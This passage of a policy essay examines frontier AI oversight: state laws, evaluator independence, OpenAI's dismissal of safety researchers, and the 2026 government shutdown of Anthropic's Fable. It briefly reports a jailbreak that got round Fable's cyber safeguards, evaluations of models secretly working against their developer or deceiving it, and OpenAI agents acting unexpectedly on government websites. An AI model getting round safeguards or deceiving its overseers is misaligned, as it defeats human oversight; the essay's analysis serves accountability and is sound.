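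SB 53 would require Cedar to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but Cedar would face no fine under the act for failing to do so, an oddity the table does not show. The reporting duties apply to every frontier developer, while the penalty clause applies only to large ones. An Assembly committee had earlier proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million, which would have made Cedar a large developer. Even with that threshold, California might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, and nobody could recall the copies that people had already downloaded. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), but that does not solve the problem of collecting fines.

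Someone could also download Cedar's model and cheaply train away its safeguards. California's definition covers only developers that have used the threshold amount of computation, so this person would apparently have no duties under the law.

A capability threshold would cover Birch, but officials would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it. One solution is to require a cheap screening test above a low computing threshold and reserve the expensive duties for models that do well on it. The EU has a version of this, since the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less computing power than the threshold. The approach would cost small developers some money, and screening tests go out of date quickly. It still seems better than using revenue alone, which measures a company's ability to pay for compliance but is a poor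 guide to what its model can do.

### What the laws have produced so far

Nobody outside the California government knows how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records law, as are large developers' quarterly summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The office must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. New York's first annual report of this kind is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

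The first public allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without extra safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), the group replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, weaker model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of it. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law, but it has not announced a case over the model. The dispute was over an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI itself had written, and a law with minimum standards would leave less room for such disputes.

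Officials have relied on older laws in the larger investigations. Bonta opened a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The claims from his lawsuit reported in the press do not depend on SB 53. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was investigating the whole industry, and that Iowa's attorney general was leading 15 states in seeking information from OpenAI. The group includes Republican-led states such as Texas, Alabama and Utah.

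No fine under SB 53 has become public, nor has any fine on a frontier developer under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because SB 53 is less than a year old, the Commission gained its power to fine only four months ago, and large cases normally take longer than that.

Evidence on costs is just as limited, because neither governments nor developers have published measured figures for complying with these laws. The nearest comparison may be the American rule, introduced after the Enron scandal, that requires large listed companies to pay for an audit of their financial controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2009 that compliance cost these companies an average of about $2.3 million a year. An AI audit could cost more, since the methods are new and few people are qualified, but for a developer with $500 million in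 revenue, even $5 million would be only 1% of that revenue. A legislature could find out the actual cost by requiring developers to report what they spend on compliance.

### Signs of obedience on paper

The first sign of a weak framework is that it would suit any company. A useful one names a test, a result that would cause concern, and what the company will do if it gets that result. To check whether a framework is too generic, officials can remove the company's name and ask an expert to work out which models it describes. They can also compare successive versions. If a developer raises a danger threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, its published justification deserves close attention.

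Transparency reports can fail in a similar way. A company may report that it carried out an assessment but leave out the result, or redact what an outsider would need to judge the assessment. SB 53 makes companies describe and justify their redactions, so officials can count them and compare developers.

California's first figures on incidents could show none even if the companies obeyed the law, because its definition leaves out most events in which nobody is hurt. Bonta has spoken of "80 known incidents", and OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If the state reports no incidents for the same period, the legislature should change the definition. A count of zero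 would be much more suspicious if the definition were as broad as the FRONTIER Act's.

Audits should sometimes find fault. If every developer passes every year, the auditors may be checking only that documents exist. It is also a bad sign if a company changes auditors after a critical report, or if its audit reports keep listing records the auditor was not allowed to see.

The best evidence that a company takes its framework seriously is that the framework has changed its decisions. After a year or two, the company should be able to name a release it delayed, an internal use it restricted or an experiment it stopped because of a test result. A committee could ask each developer for one example, in private if necessary, and for the documents written at the time.

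## Making regulators and evaluators independent

Frameworks, incident reports and audits are useful only if someone can tell a developer that it has fallen short without suffering for it. That person may work for a government, an auditing firm, a charity or the developer itself. Five questions show how free they are to report bad news:

1. Who appoints the checker? A developer that makes the choice can avoid anyone strict.
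2. Who pays? A checker who lives on a developer's fees has something to lose by displeasing it.
3. Who grants access? A checker can find faults only in the models and records that somebody lets them see.
4. Who sees the findings? If only the developer does, it can quietly ignore them.
5. Who can end the arrangement? A checker whom the developer can drop has to think about the next contract.

AISI is only partly independent. Ministers control it and taxpayers fund it, so no developer can cut its budget. But developers decide whether to hand over their models, and in September the White House asked two of them to withhold new ones. The Trump administration has since lifted that block, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, but could presumably restore it.

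### A separate regulator for Britain

On 18 November 2026 a House of Commons select committee of seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats called for a regulator with legal powers, separate from AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

1. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
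2. Officials have no legal power to obtain models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment are too weak.
5. Developers don't have to produce safety evidence before a release.
6. They don't have to report incidents and near misses.
7. Officials cannot restrict or halt unsafe development or deployment.
8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as models that anyone can download.
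9. Liability is unclear, and people who suffer harm have too few routes to compensation.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

A House of Commons committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October and put their evidence to four developers the same day, as it described in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The developers said they would not release unsafe models. But each developer sets its own safety thresholds and judges whether its systems meet them, according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

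AISI can't overrule a company's judgement without legal powers. Parliament could give it those powers, but the committee wants a separate body to hold them, with AISI supplying technical evidence. One good reason to separate the roles is that engineers talk more freely to people who cannot punish them, which is why American pilots send their confidential reports to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. A body that has helped a company design a safeguard may also be slow to declare it inadequate.

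The drawback is that few people can do this work, so a new regulator would have to compete with AISI for staff or use AISI's results. If it used those results to punish companies, developers would soon treat AISI's testers as investigators. Legislators could reduce that problem by specifying in advance which findings AISI must pass on. For example, AISI might have to report a dangerous ability that the developer had failed to control, but not every fault its testers found in an unfinished model.

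Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept. This is sensible because science can't settle that question. Experts might estimate that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a thousand people, but they have no special authority to say whether the model's benefits justify the risk. In Britain, a regulator has proposed limits on risk before. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive published figures for tolerable risk. It treated a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industrial hazard should normally impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as low enough for most people to accept. Ministers have more democratic authority to set such limits, but they also want investment from the companies the limits would restrain. The committee therefore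 wants the public to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, and to have a right to challenge them.

Nuclear engineers could estimate those risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but there are no equivalent rates for a model that deceives its developer. An AI limit would probably have to start with observable things, such as whether a model can break into a defended network and whether outsiders can get round the model's safeguards. Until someone writes such a limit, the regulator will have nothing firm to compare a developer's safety evidence with, so the first gap on the list affects most of the others.

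In February ministers were still defending their reliance on existing regulators. Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan, the AI minister, which British regulators could block an AI system if they found a serious risk before its release. He could cite only rules on automated decisions about people, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The committee later also recommended a single AI regulator.

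Andy Burnham has moved towards the committees' view without accepting their remedy. On 30 November he said that independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risk, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But he offered companies AISI's help instead of giving AISI a right to enter them. The select committee wants its bill in the next session of Parliament, which is unlikely to begin before late 2027, so a new regulator could hardly start work before 2028.

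### The Commerce Department's two jobs

CAISI has much the same strengths and weaknesses as AISI. Congress funds it, developers grant it access, and officials decide what to publish. However, it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took "safety" out of the institute's name and told it to support innovation as well as test models. He also wanted it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, a strange task for a body that assesses the same technology's dangers.

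The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and judged whether reactors were safe until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs because critics no longer trusted the commission's judgement. Separating the jobs does not always prevent safety failures. Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation in 1996, long before the agency's failures over the Boeing 737 MAX.

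The FRONTIER Act would improve access by requiring large developers to submit reports and undergo audits. But the official in charge would still be an under secretary in the Commerce Department, whom the president nominates, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss. A president could press the under secretary to go easy on a developer the president liked or be harder on one the president disliked. Congress might prefer a commission whose members serve fixed terms, but the president may be able to remove them as well. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that protected the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal, and challenges to similar protection for commissions followed. Publishing reasons for each decision would be a weaker safeguard, but easier to defend in court.

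### Private evaluators and the lenient auditor

In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets, in which governments would set the results they wanted and license private organisations to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these organisations but could choose which. Competition would reward better methods of testing, and officials would check the licensed organisations instead of every model.

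California has started to build such a system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November a panel that included Hadfield recommended going further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel proposed that the state set minimum safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing during training and development as well as at release.

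But competition can also reward leniency. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects nine more years of work if the developer is happy. A critical report puts $45 million at risk. Suppose also that the auditor would lose a licence worth $200 million if officials caught it giving a false pass. If they catch only one false pass in 20, the expected penalty is $10 million, so a false pass is more profitable than a critical report. Officials would have to catch more than 22.5% of false passes to reverse that. A licence therefore does little to keep auditors honest unless officials regularly repeat some of their work.

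An experiment in India shows that changing who appoints and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator on a trial covering 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited polluted less.

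The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether assignment, pay or checking mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than safety. A second team can rerun a hacking test on the same model, but it has no instrument to measure whether a developer's precautions were adequate. Still, the Indian method would be fairly easy to copy. Newsom's panel suggested that state officials consider assigning evaluations themselves, and that California license auditors and be able to revoke licences, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

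### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, and can watch a model during training, read internal discussions and ask engineers why they made a decision. An outside tester who receives a finished model for two weeks can do none of this. The weakness of embedding is that the developer controls the evaluator's access.

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for this work. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* misreports this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations directly at first, but thinks the money should eventually come from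 a pooled fund or from government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Anthropic chose Accenture as the evaluator, pays it and grants it access. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. But Accenture is too big to need the fees. Even if it received the whole $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

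Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a more serious conflict. In December 2025 the two companies formed a group to sell Claude to large organisations and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it (Anthropic 2025). A damaging finding about Claude would make it harder to sell. On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. They said an evaluator should not be owned or governed by frontier developers, have other significant business with them, or receive payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition.

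METR, a nonprofit, comes much closer to meeting those conditions. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to use its own funds for any embedded work at Anthropic. David Sacks and others object to its personal ties. The American Conservative reports that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This tie is a good reason not to make METR Anthropic's only evaluator, but it does not show that METR has softened a finding. METR also loses no fee when it criticises a developer.

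Yet METR still needs developers to let it in. One of its staff, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies go on working with them. Its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows how access limits what evaluators can learn. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, at first had two days on site at OpenAI, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Those details come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

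In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz describes the terms of these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, over four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to and can withhold material |
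| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind | One run only, a narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful studies by capable people, and no law required OpenAI to allow them, but none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo's terms on publication are the most carefully balanced. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal weakens its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms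 it, but it can say if OpenAI refuses to do so.

A developer has legitimate reasons for some of these limits, since an outsider who can read all its code could also leak it. A law could address that concern with security checks and criminal penalties for leaks, while letting the evaluator decide which staff to interview.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry.

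Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

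OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement.

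The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has real secrets to protect, and the researchers may not know everything its investigation found. But OpenAI has asked people to trust its conclusion without showing them the evidence. Korbak also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI's November agreement with METR counts against that, although its narrow terms lend some support to a milder version of his fear.

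The dismissals could damage outside evaluation whatever the motive. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to say very little. A law could require each developer to name staff who may answer an evaluator's questions, and to give the regulator written reasons if it dismisses any of them. It could also protect honest answers given through a secure channel.

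### An industry body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body for AI, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment.

FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its members fund it and elect some of its board, so its funding and appointments don't look independent. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals, and FINRA can demand members' records and fine or expel them. Federal law requires brokers who deal with the public to join, so a firm that dislikes FINRA's findings can't leave without giving up most of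 its business. An AI body that companies could leave at will would lack the compulsory membership that helps make FINRA work.

An AI body funded by a few developers would also depend heavily on each of them. No single broker pays much of FINRA's budget, but if five frontier developers shared the cost equally, each would supply a fifth of the body's income. The developers could also set tests that suited their own products. The American Conservative calls the whole programme of jointly slowing AI a cartel, partly because Amodei wants a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety. A body that controlled releases could help established companies keep out a rival, so a government should appoint most of its board and hear complaints from newcomers.

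An AI company might fear that an accident at a rival will bring harsh rules on the whole industry. Nuclear operators founded their own inspection body for that reason after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A federal regulator that could close plants backed the body, which gave operators a strong reason to listen to their peers.

Sacks objects that models would have to queue for tests, which would delay their release. The wait would depend mostly on the testing body's spare capacity. For example, a body might test one model at a time, take 20 days for each, and receive models at random intervals. The standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of 10 days before a test begins if its testers are busy half the time, and 90 days if they are busy 90% of the time. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a body that keeps its staff fully occupied to save money, but much weaker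 against one that has spare testers or starts its tests while a model is still in training.

Self-regulation can also fail simply because inspectors miss wrongdoing. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, ran a fraud of tens of billions of dollars for years. FINRA and its predecessor inspected his brokerage firm repeatedly and missed it. The SEC, which had no members to please, missed it too. Its inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints and had sent inexperienced staff who never verified that Madoff was making the trades he reported.

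### How the aviation regulator relied on Boeing

American aviation offers a well-documented case of a regulator that let a company check its own work. An aircraft maker cannot sell a new design until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part, so it authorises some of the maker's employees to approve work on its behalf. In 2009 Boeing began running its own certification unit under this system. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45.

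Boeing appointed the unit's members, paid them and managed their careers. They had excellent access because they worked at Boeing, but their findings normally reached the FAA through Boeing's managers. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had also delegated more as the project went on, from 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the MAX met FAA rules at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

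The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail. According to the inspector general, FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

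In September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but the FAA did not hear of it. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied reported undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

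An international panel of aviation authorities reached similar conclusions in 2019 about the pressure on Boeing's staff and the shortage of FAA specialists. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and worth keeping. While the FAA delegated heavily, American airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year.

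Congress kept delegation but changed the answers to some of the five questions. Under a December 2020 law, the FAA approves the individual members of these company units and assigns its own advisers to them. Companies must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, and managers may not interfere with employees who act on the agency's behalf.

Several of these lessons apply to AI. An evaluator whom a developer employs or pays needs a way to contact officials privately. A regulator should track how much it delegates in total, because each small step can look reasonable on its own. It should also require a new assessment when the product changes, as the select committee recommends for AI. A developer can give a tested model new tools or remove a safeguard, much as Boeing strengthened MCAS after its early analysis.

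Other parts of the comparison fail. Aviation has a shared target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and decades of crash investigations that show whether engineers' methods work. AI evaluators have neither, so even an honest and independent one could be badly wrong. Unlike Boeing's checkers, licensed evaluators are not employed by the company they check, which makes them freer to complain but less likely to notice a change that nobody mentions. The FAA also always had the legal power to refuse a certificate, while CAISI and AISI have no right to keep a model off the market, however much they know about it.

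### The cost of keeping too far away

Officials need enough contact with AI developers to understand the technology, though a government could read the Boeing case as a reason to keep them well away. The FAA's specialists knew too little about MCAS, and the SEC's staff didn't know how to test Madoff's story. Distance would have made both problems worse. Frontier AI also changes faster than aircraft do, and officials can see an unreleased model in use only inside the company that built it. An official who has never watched a training run may not know which records to ask for, or may accept an explanation that an engineer would find absurd.

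Nuclear regulators in the United States work closely with the industry but stay independent of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. It appoints them and pays their salaries, largely from compulsory fees on the industry. The inspectors have a legal right to go where they need to, the commission publishes most of their reports, and no operator can remove them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing examiners inside AI companies, modeled on nuclear inspection and bank supervision. It points out that the Pentagon already places staff in weapons factories to watch the work as it happens.

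Such inspectors would be harder for a developer to influence through money or access than Accenture or METR, but they could still come to see things as the company does. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis, and he found that staff stationed at banks had become too deferential to those banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors after seven years at most. Seven years is too long in AI, where a company's methods can change completely in two, but moving inspectors every few months would waste what they had learned. An AI inspectorate might rotate its inspectors between developers about every 18 months and have a second team repeat some of their checks.

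Rotation doesn't stop inspectors from hoping for a job with a developer, which can offer several times a government salary. American bank regulators can pay more than most federal agencies, and a legislature could let an AI regulator do the same and charge developers fees to cover the higher salaries. It could also make departing inspectors wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected. A longer wait would protect independence better, but it would deter the people with the most useful experience, who usually expect to return to the industry.

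## Giving government the power to stop a model

An evaluator who finds a dangerous model achieves little unless someone can make the developer stop using it. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could force a model off the market worldwide within hours, without any law written for that purpose.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that used it to defend their software. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials about the launch several times and that they had not objected.

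Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the news reached the government almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that other companies' frontier models worried him too. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cited a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable. At least five other companies also called officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

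The two sides disagree about how Friday 12 June began. The times below are Eastern.

- **Morning:** Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.
- **1 pm:** An Anthropic source says the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details.
- **5:21 pm:** Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.
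- **About 10 pm:** Both models were offline for everyone, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

The letter did not explain the danger, and officials gave their reasons later, mostly through the press. David Sacks said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but could not say on what evidence.

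The jailbreak may not have been the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that officials had already approved. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It said this had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

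Anthropic's later tests supported this. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and chose the outside expert, but officials had the report and could have repeated the tests within days.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, though Fortune (2026) noted that the letter left the restrictions on Fable unchanged. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

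### An old law for a new purpose

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an item that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

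The regulation concerns a few countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country, including allies. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although customers receive the model's answers and not the model. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

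The department could reply that a rival can ask a model vast numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "very shaky".

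A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Such lawsuits are harder to win than most challenges to an agency, because Congress exempted export controls from the law that courts normally use to review agency decisions. A company can argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it usually can't ask a judge to decide whether the evidence justified the controls.

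### Whether a statute would make things better

Supporters of legislation conclude that the power to stop a model already exists and needs rules. Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Mowshowitz wants a formal power that a developer can quickly challenge in court. Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

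Sceptics think the June order showed how officials would use such a power. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme caution about national security. The government was already fighting the company in court over its exclusion from military work, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why only Anthropic received a letter. But another person familiar with events predicted that companies would now be afraid to cross the White House. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported critics' fears that officials would use licences to block "woke" models or extract favours.

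The sceptics' evidence is a strong reason to limit the power, but it gives little reason to do without a statute, because the government could still use export controls to stop a model. A new law would help only if it also restricted that use of export controls. The FRONTIER Act attempts this by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, officials could give a different reason, such as the danger of foreign military use cited in Lutnick's letter, and a court would then have to decide whether that was their real reason.

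### The commerce secretary's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would have to consult the department's under secretary for AI security but would not need that official's agreement. The risk would have to be "present or impending", according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office.

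The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary stated in writing that there was no time. The order would last 45 days at most. To continue the halt, the secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed with a new finding.

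A developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and rule. The department would have to share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. In federal contracting rules, that phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a lower standard than "more likely than not". The secretary would choose who ran the hearing, so the official who ordered the halt would also control the appeal.

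A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. It could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except to hear a claim that the power itself was unconstitutional.

Lutnick could therefore have kept Fable offline for the same 18 days under this bill without a judge examining his evidence. But he would have had to tell Anthropic what worried him and what would end the order, and send Congress his reasons within three days. He might also have struggled to justify a final order. The bill counts a model's help with a cyber weapon only if that help is not otherwise publicly available, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the help described in Amazon's report was publicly available elsewhere.

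### A judge's permission

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before stopping a model, including one that a developer uses only internally. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace and chemical hazards.

Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should halt the model first and argue later. He noted that even workplace safety law lets a judge order a temporary halt without notice to the employer. A judge can sign an emergency order within hours, so the standard of proof may matter more than the need for a judge's approval. A careful judge would probably have refused to take Fable offline based on Amazon's report if the law required a finding of imminent catastrophe. The same judge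 might also refuse when the danger was real but the evidence was incomplete.

States are already asking courts for something similar without a new statute. According to Mowshowitz, eight states suing OpenAI want an order barring any further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards.

### Acting after an incident

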